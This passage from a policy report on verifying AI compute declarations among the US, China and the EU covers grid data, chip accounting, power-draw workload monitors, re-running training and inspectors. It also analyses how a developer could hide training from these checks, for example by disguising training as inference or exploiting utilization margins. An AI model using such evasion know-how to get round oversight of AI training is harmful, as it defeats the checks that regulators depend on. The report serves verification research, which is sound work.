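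The best test on real grid data comes from engineers at Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the world's largest cluster of data centers, in Northern Virginia. In *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues (2026) grouped 46 transformers by how their load changed over two days in August 2024. Seven had daily swings about four to five times as large as the rest and peaked when the weather was hottest. The engineers took these seven to serve mainly homes and businesses, and attributed the flatter loads of the other 39 to data centers.

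The separation looks clear, but Ghosh and colleagues give no accuracy figure, because Dominion can't see what each transformer supplies. Some probably serve both homes and data centers. The two days were also a Saturday and a Sunday, when an office's load may be fairly flat too.

Even 90% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a grid company has 100,000 large customers, of which 500 are data centers, and the software correctly classifies 90% of each group. It would flag 450 data centers and 9,950 other buildings, so more than 95% of its alerts would be wrong. The company could avoid most of these false alarms by starting with its biggest customers. If 1,000 of them draw more than 10 MW and 300 of those are data centers, the software would flag 270 data centers and only 70 other sites. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest starting with areas of high, steady consumption and checking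 a small sample by hand.

Only the grid company has the meter readings, so this method would help a government check its own companies. A rival government would have to trust the result or obtain the readings.

### Adding up a list of sites

Researchers can also estimate electricity use by listing data centers and multiplying their power capacity by assumed hours of use. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) describes a Harvard-led study, published in *Nature Sustainability*, that located 403 of the largest US data centers and mapped their buildings. The study estimated that these data centers use 82 TWh a year, which is about 2% of US electricity and an average of 23 MW per site.

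The study almost certainly undercounts data centers as a whole, because it included only very large sites that the researchers could verify. Its 142 sites in Virginia account for about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion, the largest seller there, says that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The two percentages are shares of different totals, but that cannot explain the whole gap.

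The total depends heavily on how many data centers are listed. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* covers about 2,800 data centers operating in 2025 and puts their electricity use at roughly 250 TWh. That is about seven times as many sites as on the shorter list, using about three times as much electricity.

A list of data centers that is a year or two out of date can also miss a large part of AI's electricity use, even if all its figures are correct. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, mostly in the United States and mostly opened since 2024, can draw a combined 20.4 GW, including cooling. Epoch AI says such sites typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, which would come to 107 to 143 TWh a year. Those 99 sites may already use more electricity than the 403 in the Harvard-led study.

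### Counting chips from the factory

A country's total stock of chips follows from a simple account:

Chips in the country = domestic output + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − retired chips

Domestic output has the firmest limits, because advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and China can make only a little of it. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much of this memory as China's usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A declaration far above that limit would be false, whatever its author said about individual factories.

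Licences and customs records document legal chip imports, which can be very large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An account that omitted one licensing decision could therefore be wrong by several years of domestic production.

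Chips are also sold before they are put to use. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if chips take four months to go from sale to operation, as Cottier and Bye assumed for Huawei, the total sold would be about 50% higher than the total running. A government that declared only its working chips would then appear to be hiding about a third of the chips sold.

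Smuggling is the largest gap in chip accounts. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for China differ by enough chips to fill 26 clusters like the hypothetical one, so chip accounts can confirm a national total only roughly.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips, while a covert site could be anywhere. They suggest that the approximate locations of future chips could be checked by measuring how long their signals take to reach servers around the world. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so these chips would need much better protection against tampering than current chips have.

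### A ceiling on what a site could have done

Once an analyst has a number of chips, the formula from the chip method gives the most computation that the site could do in a year. For 50,000 H100s at 40% utilization:

50,000 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds = 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The hypothetical pre-training run took 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the site could complete nearly nine such runs in a year. At the same utilization, it could instead use the finished model to write about two billion 1,000-token answers a day. A satellite image would look the same in both cases.

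The ceiling is uncertain. An outsider who estimated 36,000 to 70,000 chips from the cooling equipment and assumed utilization of 20% to 60% would calculate between 2.2 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3 to 18 runs.

The ceiling is more useful for ruling out declarations. At 40% utilization, a site with 5,000 H100s could do at most 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the invented run would take about 14 months there. A declaration that the site completed it in 42 days would be false.

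### Small, buried, scattered and foreign sites

The same arithmetic shows how large a secret site would have to be. These figures assume H100s running for a year at 40% utilization:

| Secret run | H100s needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1.2 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 12 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 117 MW |
| 10^28 FLOP | 800,000 | 1,165 MW |

Chips like those at Colossus 2 would need about 40% less power. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach roughly 100 MW, and it estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. More than half may therefore be at sites that the best public survey has missed or doesn't cover. A rival could expect to notice a site built for a secret run of 10^28 FLOP within a year, and would have a fair chance of noticing one built for 10^27. It couldn't rule out a run of 10^26, the threshold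 in the California and New York laws, because a 12 MW site looks like many ordinary data centers.

Burying a site would hide the buildings but not the heat. A river flowing at ten cubic meters a second could absorb all 73 MW from the invented site while warming by less than 2°C. Thermal images might detect that warming, though a state could put the site beside a power station that already warms the river. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images to tell whether a site is operating, but it takes them from drones, which a rival could hardly fly over a secret site. A buried site still needs chips and a large power supply, so the chip accounts and spies would be more useful than images of the ground.

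A state could also split the invented run among twelve sites, each with 5,000 H100s and needing about 7 MW. Together they could finish it in about 35 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. They would probably take longer because chips in different cities exchange data more slowly, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in training methods to let many data centers act as one. They conclude that monitors may have to cover even fairly small sites. A perfect account of the country's stock would still include the 60,000 chips, but in today's accounts the uncertainty about smuggling is large enough to hide them.

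Images can show a cloud data center abroad, but not who is using it. Epoch AI says that arrangements between AI companies and their cloud providers are often secret. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, for example, but no photograph shows how they divide it. Similarly, an image of a data center in Malaysia reveals how much computing power is there, but not how much of it a Chinese developer has rented. That information is in the cloud provider's contracts and bills. The host government can demand to see them, and the new American licensing rule gives the US government a reason to ask for them.

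## Checking a declared training run, and ranking the figures by how hard they are to fake

An outside analyst can set an upper limit on what a data center could have computed, but finding out what it did compute requires going inside or getting records from its operator.

Suppose the invented developer declares its pre-training run: 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 50,000 H100s over 42 days. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check that the declaration is both correct and complete, as with a nuclear declaration. These checks need different evidence. Repeating part of the run can show that the description is true, but it wouldn't reveal a second model trained on the same chips in spare hours. Inspectors might find that second model by adding up the chips' hours, though the total can't show that the first model is what the developer claims.

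Baker and colleagues treat a system of checks as roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will exploit the weakest check. Their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The invented run is well within that range, but a small fine-tuning job could be smaller than the margin of error.

### Accounting for the hours

The invented developer's chips were available for 50.4 million chip-hours (50,000 chips × 1,008 hours). To look for hidden work, an inspector calculates how many of those hours the declared run needed:

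Chip-hours needed = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP an hour at FP16. At 40% utilization, the declared run needs about 50 million chip-hours, which leaves no chip time for other work.

The weak point is the 40% utilization figure. If the developer actually reached 50%, it could finish the declared run in about 34 days and spend the other eight on a secret run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the best utilization anyone could achieve in practice. This would stop a developer from hiding a run this way, but an honest developer at 40% would then have ten million chip-hours that it couldn't explain. They propose giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed figure, and they admit that this amounts to technology transfer. The US government seems very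 unlikely to agree to give Chinese developers that help.

Cloud providers often have a record of the hours, separate from the developer's, in their allocation logs, bills and usage data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which each provider uses these records to calculate a customer's total FLOP with the chip formula. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that such data is "highly feasible" to collect, since providers already use it for billing and fraud detection.

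Erben and colleagues point out that provider records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used the chips for other things. A customer could also split its work among several providers, so audits would need a way for providers to pool their records. Some developers and providers belong to the same company. A further problem for the EU is that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a voluntary system, in which a developer asks its provider for the records and submits them as evidence. This would require no new technology or law.

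A regulator can also compare a developer's estimates from different methods. The European Commission can already demand the documents needed for this under the AI Act. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the chip estimate and the design estimate as evidence of a breach, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Tenfold seems much too generous near a threshold. A developer could declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its design and 7.2 × 10^25 from its chips and still be within that limit. The regulator should at least ask questions about any gap of more than twofold.

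Electricity use gives a third estimate of chip-hours. If the invented developer's servers used 51 GWh and each eight-chip server drew 7.92 kW, the median that Latif and colleagues measured during language-model training, the servers ran for 6.4 million hours. That is 51.5 million chip-hours, within about 2% of the declared figure. The match is this close because the invented numbers are tidy, but the test would still be useful with real ones, since the energy figure can come from a utility. All these comparisons show only that a declaration is consistent, and a developer could make up a consistent set of documents.

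### Estimating computation from power

An experiment in 2026 tested whether an inspector could estimate training compute without seeing the developer's code. The experimenter ran 88 versions of a language-model training job on a machine with two V100s, an older Nvidia chip, varying the model's shape and the amount of text in each step. Software provided the true number of operations for each job. The experimenter used a random two-thirds of the jobs to calibrate the estimate, mainly by working out how much energy an operation took, and then estimated the compute of the rest. The experimenter repeated this 200 times with different random splits.

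| Signals | Method | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Power, memory activity, traffic between the chips | Simple formula | 15.1% |
| Power alone | Simple formula | 12.9% |
| All three | Small neural network | 10.4% |

Power alone did better than the simple formula that used more signals, which is encouraging because power is the easiest of the three signals to measure from outside the chip. For the invented run, an error of 10.4% would be about 0.75 × 10^25 FLOP. When the experimenter tried to deceive the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An underestimate that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP appear to be at the 10^26 threshold.

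The experiment's conditions were more favorable than those of a real inspection. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, which the operator controls. Every job used FP16 and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time, and the experimenter acted as both the inspector and the cheat.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, set a much harder test. They assumed a perfect meter that nobody could tamper with, and calculated the most hidden computation that its readings could fail to rule out. The basic relationship is

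Energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The meter measures only the left side. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored, all of which the operator chooses. Kimpson and colleagues measured how far these vary on A100s and expressed the result as a share of what the machines could do at full speed in the declared number format. For the invented cluster, full speed for 42 days is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the same shares held for its H100s, the results would be:

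| What the inspector has | Share that could stay hidden | In the invented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 116% | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Power readings alone, a cheating schedule they examined | At least 41% | 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Power readings plus re-running and the tightest other restrictions | 5.9% | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

(The share can exceed 100% because a chip runs faster in a smaller number format than the declared one.)

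These results are compatible with the V100 experiment. An error of 10% to 13% is typical for honest jobs similar to those in the calibration. The 116% is the most that a determined cheat might hide, and Kimpson and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that could overstate it. A regulator checking a company that mostly wants to comply can reasonably expect errors nearer 10% to 13%, but a government checking a rival should plan for 116%. Even with every restriction in place, the amount that could stay hidden is slightly more than the EU's threshold.

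### Recognizing what kind of work is running

Power draw is a better guide to whether chips are training a model than to how much computation they have done. During training, the chips repeatedly compute, exchange results and update the model, and their power draw changes at each stage.

To look for this pattern, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software that had learned from some of the models distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on the others. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training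 under three of the disguises. Under the hardest, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69%.

A verifier can learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, so it doesn't have to anticipate disguises. Kimpson (2026) tried this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The software learned only from recordings of the chip idling or running inference. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training that interrupted inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

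The method depends on honest and complete reference recordings. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that the monitor was useless. But if the operator trained a model while the inspector was making the reference, the monitor could miss later training, without any false alarms during permitted work to reveal the problem. The inspector would therefore have to control the machine during the recording, which removes some of the benefit of measuring from outside.

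### From one chip to a data center

Nobody has shown that the FLOP estimate works at the scale of the invented run. A cluster of 50,000 H100s has 25,000 times as many chips as the test machine, and its chips spend time waiting for one another. An inspector would have to recalibrate for every type of chip. Measuring at the server or the building is simpler than at each chip, but the reading includes power used by fans, ordinary processors and cooling, which the inspector has to subtract. Baker and colleagues think that small error bars might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

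False alarms also increase with the number of chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 50,000 chips would raise about 5,700 an hour. An inspector could ignore single alarms and act only when many monitors raise them at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at the same time.

Larger training runs may be easier to recognize for the same reason. The chips in a large run speed up and slow down in step, about once a second, and a meter for the whole building can detect this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When the operator hid nothing, their method recognized at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective of the eight ways of hiding they tested escaped detection in up to 73%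 of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, hiding this way took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a utility's billing meter, which normally totals consumption over many minutes, would be too slow.

All of this evidence comes from simulated power data. The simulated data center also gave 90% of its AI power to one main job. Real sites often run a mixture, and a training run that used a tenth of a busy site's power would leave a much fainter trace. Other work with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms. Climate simulations and financial models can draw steady high power much as AI does, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that power alone can't distinguish them from training.

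Mixed work would make the FLOP estimate even less accurate. Energy per useful operation can differ by a factor of 40 on the same chip, as the A100 test with small and large batches of text showed. An estimator fitted to data from busy training chips would badly overestimate the computation at a site used mostly to answer users' questions. For now, power data from a shared site can help show that large-scale training is going on, but it can't supply a FLOP total for one model.

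### Records from the chips and the network

Chips already record their own power, temperature and activity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that identified training from such records with about 98% accuracy. But the operator's software reads out the records, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones.

To prevent this, a chip could sign its own records with a secret key that the operator can't read. Baker and colleagues describe chips that issue a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Parts of this exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced features that let a chip run an approved program on data that neither party can read, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial with Anthropic. The security isn't good enough to rely on against a government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in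 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. If four million H100s turned out to be insecure, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. Erben and colleagues judge that the technology for complete monitoring through chips isn't available yet, and that such monitoring would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers.

Network equipment can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chips. A device could copy a sample of the data passing between servers, and an inspector could compare it with the declared work. Tapping every link between chips would mean redesigning the hardware that connects them, and the inspector would need the keys to any encrypted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, still only a proposal, that would record traffic on the link between the data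 center and the outside world for an inspector to check against the declared work.

Scher and Thiergart would use the network to prevent training rather than to observe it. They suggest putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could still serve users, because a 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes. Training the invented model across many groups would mean repeatedly sending adjustments to 400 billion parameters, or about 800 GB at two bytes each, over the slow connections. They think the scheme would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. It would suit a site that declares only inference. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication.

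### Repeating part of the run

The most direct way to check a declared run is to do some of it again:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model every hour and records the code and data that it used in between. Over 42 days this produces about 1,000 copies.
2. After the run, the inspector picks some of those hours at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the copy from the start of each chosen hour, repeats the hour's work and compares the result with the next copy.

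Each hour of the invented run took 50,000 chip-hours. Repeating ten of them would take 500,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the run, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do this work in three weeks. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the hours, ten samples would have a 65% chance of including at least one falsified hour. Thirty samples would have a 96% chance and take about nine weeks.

The inspector would also learn the model's exact size and the number of tokens in each sampled hour, the two inputs to the design formula. A successful check would therefore confirm the FLOP figure far more precisely than any power meter could.

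The same job can give slightly different results on a different type of chip, and even on the same type from one run to the next, so the inspector has to decide how close a match to accept. Baker and colleagues think the random variation between runs is small compared with the signs of cheating, at least in some training experiments, but they don't say the same about the variation between types of chip. A developer might also fabricate a history that passes the test. Researchers have found defenses, such as making the developer process its data in a random order it can't choose, but have done little testing of them. Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own training data as it goes, so this check would be weakest for the invented run's 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

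The larger obstacle is that the computer would hold the developer's code, data and model, its most valuable assets. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and guard the machines while the developer's side controls what leaves the building, so that little more than a pass or fail result gets out. No such facility exists between the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart consider it very hard to achieve and expect most verification methods to need years of research.

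### Inspectors and employees

If governments let them in, inspectors could today start the chip counts that Scher and Thiergart propose, and could install cameras to show that no chips leave. They could check a random sample of servers instead of all 6,250 in the invented cluster. If 5% of the servers were missing or held different chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those. The managed-access rules that protect secrets in chemical plants would probably work here too, since counting chips doesn't require looking at code. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

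Employees know what the hardware in a building is used for, which a count does not show. Large models involve many people: OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues want companies to send staff regularly to an office that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell which employee has reported something. Each visitor would see the parts of the declaration about their own work and could say whether they are true. An engineer who had spent a month generating synthetic data would notice if the declaration left it out.

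Financial rewards for whistleblowers have worked elsewhere. Baker and colleagues estimate that tips contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines imposed by the US financial regulator in 2023. The EU's AI Act already extends the bloc's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act.

The great advantage of these methods is that they need no new inventions. They also check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. Nobody knows how well they would work against a government that gave a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team. Such a team could get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering. Still, employees make the technical checks harder to beat, because tampering with meters or forging a training history also takes people.

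### Ranking the figures

The figures in a declaration differ a lot in how hard they are to fake. This ranking runs from hardest to easiest. The errors are rough and assume the checker has the access listed.

| Figure | Who can check it | Likely error | Cheapest lie | Secrets exposed by checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Site power | Rivals, from images; the grid company | Factor of 1.4 from images | Build cooling for machines that aren't there | Almost none |
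| 2. Metered energy | The grid company; inspectors with meters | A few percent | Leave out electricity generated on site | How busy the site is |
| 3. Chip count | Inspectors; chip sellers, in part | A few percent | Keep some chips at an undeclared site | Chip types and layout |
| 4. Chip-hours | The cloud provider; inspectors with server meters | About 10% | Record working hours as idle or as another customer's | Who uses the chips, and when |
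| 5. Training FLOP | Inspectors who know the model's design or repeat part of the run | 10% from the design; up to a factor of two between methods | Leave out an activity | Model size and data; with re-running, the code and the model itself |
| 6. Energy per model | Auditors with the site's records | 30% or more | Assign shared energy to another model | How the developer divides its machines |
| 7. Cost | Financial auditors | Several-fold | Count only the final run | Prices, contracts and salaries |

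Site power is the hardest figure to fake because a developer would have to pay for a decoy data center. Cost is the easiest because a developer can change it greatly without inventing any numbers. Suppose chips rent for $2 an hour and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the rental price, the hypothetical pre-training run costs about $100 million. A developer that owns its chips could count only the electricity and report $4.3 million. Both figures would be correct for the expenses they include.

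The middle rankings are less certain. Training FLOP would move up to third place or higher if there were a trusted cluster for re-running training. Chip-hours would fall if the developer owned its data center, because there would be no bill from an outside provider.

The figures that are easiest to check are the least informative about any particular model. Site power covers everything in the building. To work out one model's share, an inspector has to know which chips are inside, how many hours they ran, how efficiently they ran and which of those hours went to that model. An inspector can learn very little of this from the building and its electricity supply. The rest is in logs, code and project plans, which the developer controls and wants to keep secret. Site power is therefore a reliable and useful figure for a grid planner, but a safety regulator has to choose between that and figures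 for individual models, which are more relevant but easier to fake.

### Using several figures together

Combining the figures helps because each one limits what the others can be. Suppose an inspector knows that the invented pre-training run took 42 days but doesn't trust the declared 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Evidence | Pre-training compute could be |
|---|---|
| Images of the cooling equipment (36,000 to 70,000 chips at 20% to 60% utilization) | 2.6 to 15 × 10^25 FLOP |
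| Plus an inspector's count of 50,000 chips | 3.6 to 10.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Plus re-run samples that fix the work done per hour to within 10% | 6.5 to 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

The samples narrow the range from a factor of nearly six to a factor of 1.2. They rule out a declaration of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which the images and the count alone would have allowed if the developer had claimed a poor but possible 22% utilization.

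A developer that reports a false total must also falsify other figures to match. To hide ten million chip-hours, it would have to change the provider's bills, explain about 10 GWh of server electricity and keep the engineers who used the chips from talking. Each of these is possible, but they involve different people, any of whom could expose the lie.

That protection depends on the sources being independent. In the United States or the EU, a developer would usually have to persuade a separate utility to falsify its records, and often a separate cloud provider too. A government that controls the utility, the cloud provider and the developer could produce a full set of false records that agree with each other. A rival would then need at least one figure from its own meters or its own inspectors' counts. More figures from the government it was checking would help much less.

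## What a first exchange could contain, and whether the three would sign it

By December 2026, the United States and China had an official dialogue on AI and a plan to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither Xinhua's summary of the dialogue nor the agenda the US Treasury set out mentions compute or electricity figures, and the European Union is not part of the dialogue.

### The American and Chinese talks

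Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries first discussed AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, he and President Trump agreed to a further round of talks in November and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed superintelligence but not its definition.

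The incident channel has the same problem. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says that public statements don't explain who would staff it or which incidents qualify. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A compute threshold could help, such as an agreement to report any serious incident involving a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the governments would first have to count FLOP in the same way.

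Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover methods for testing models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But in Shenzhen he and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and the next day he told reporters that they would write safety rules together, Sputnik reported.

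Compute reporting would have to compete with other subjects for a place in these talks. In a November column for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Declaring training compute could be one of those requirements, as it already is in the EU for models above the threshold.

### What each government would gain and risk

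The United States has the most to learn, because a Chinese chip count would show how well American export controls work. Outside estimates of smuggling leave that very uncertain. Its main risk is exposing its companies' secrets, such as how many chips each one has and who rents them. A list of sites would reveal less, since outsiders have already mapped most of the big American data center campuses from permits and satellite images.

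The US government also has little data to share. Current federal rules don't require companies to report FLOP totals or chip counts. An executive order of January 2025 told the Department of Energy to draft reporting requirements for AI data centers, but President Trump revoked it that July. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. None is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Any of these regulators could collect itemized compute accounts and deal directly with the EU's AI Office.

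Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that export controls and strong security could keep frontier AI inside the United States. Domestic law could then control it, at least in the short term, without any foreign government's help, which would give Washington a reason not to sign. But the scale of chip smuggling into China makes it doubtful that export controls would work.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A technical arrangement among three governments would therefore be easier for Washington to accept than a world registry.

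The European Union has the least to fear from an exchange, because the Commission already holds electricity reports from individual data centers and can ask developers for their training compute. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. An exchange would let it check American developers' documentation against figures supplied by the United States. But EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission couldn't declare military computing. A first exchange would therefore have to be limited to civilian computing for all three parties.

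China's official documents come closest to common reporting on energy. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 calls on countries to jointly set energy-efficiency and water-efficiency standards for AI, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same month. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. According to China News Service, the foreign ministry repeated that objection on 16 November 2026, when a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries.

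Declaring chips would be much harder for Beijing because Washington could use any honest count against it. Washington could take a low count as evidence that export controls are working and should stay, or a high one as evidence that chips are leaking through and the controls should be tightened. It could promise not to use the declarations to enforce its controls, but Beijing would have little reason to believe it. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting.

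Export controls do help in one way, because concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments an agreement needs, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

### Britain's G20 year

The G20, a group of large economies, is a forum where all three have seats. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

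- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

None of them mentions compute or energy, though the second and third could include a declaration. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Leaders will then have until the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Britain has put this effort ahead of its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

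The concern behind the Compact would also change which figures matter. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript in which the prime minister quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that companies now use AI to build their next models. Most of that work is research, which the total for a final training run leaves out. A government worried about AI systems improving themselves would want to know how much computing power each developer uses for research, which no current law requires them to report.

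### Published proposals and their critics

Scher and Thiergart have published one of the most complete schemes for governments, in which inspectors would count chips and data centers would keep a registry of what their chips did. They accept that requiring so much access may be politically difficult. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests that cooperation could start much smaller, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even that.

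*Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025) proposes an American energy reporting system that would be voluntary for the first six months and later become mandatory. It would cover data centers with more than 10 MW of computing equipment and developers that train models above a set compute budget. Jhaveri and Palat also suggest that cloud providers could report on behalf of small companies. Their plan is domestic, but an international exchange would also need an annual or quarterly filing with a size threshold.

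*Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for a dialogue between governments and experts, reviews existing international efforts. Of the first 20 companies to respond to a G7 reporting framework, 18 mentioned energy or the environment. But the framework left the choice of metrics largely to the companies, and the briefing concludes that corporate disclosures are still too inconsistent to compare. This is good evidence for settling definitions before collecting reports.

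The most serious objection to sharing data is that it would help a rival choose targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centers. A government that expects such threats could see a list of its sites, chips and power supplies as a list of targets for its enemies.

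The objection is only partly right. A rival can already find the largest campuses, their substations and their gas turbines from above. A declaration would also reveal which buildings hold the best chips, and perhaps how long the backup power lasts. A form can leave out the power supply details, because nobody needs them to check a FLOP total, but the chip counts are harder to leave out. China also has more to lose than the United States, because it has fewer very large sites and publishes less about them.

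Energy looks like the easier subject to start with. The three already share a metric, PUE, China has asked for joint standards, and annual electricity use reveals less than a chip count. Tanner and colleagues cite the IEA's estimate that the United States accounted for 45% of the world's data center electricity in 2024 and China for 25%, which is about 187 and 104 TWh of the 415 TWh total. The American figure is close to the Berkeley laboratory's, but published estimates for China vary widely, so an official Chinese total with a stated boundary would be valuable.

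Critics can fairly reply that electricity use reveals little about dangerous models. Energy reporting also tends to come with climate policy, and the current US administration is leaving the UN climate convention. Tanner and colleagues say that China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in a single year, which is another reason Beijing might be happier with energy figures. Compute figures would show the United States ahead. Pairing the two would give each government one comparison that it wants published.

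### An illustrative declaration

The form below is an illustration, filled in for the invented training run and its site. No government has proposed it. It covers one 90-day quarter, in which the developer did all the work on its model at that site.

| Site field | Entry | What it covers | Error allowed | Evidence attached | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | One campus | Buildings sharing power and cooling | None | Building permit | The other two governments |
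| AI chips | 50,000 H100s | All chips on site, running or not | 1% | Purchase and server records | The other two governments |
| Peak speed | 49 EFLOPS at FP16, without sparsity | Rated speed of all the chips | 1% | Chipmaker's data sheet | Public, within a national total |
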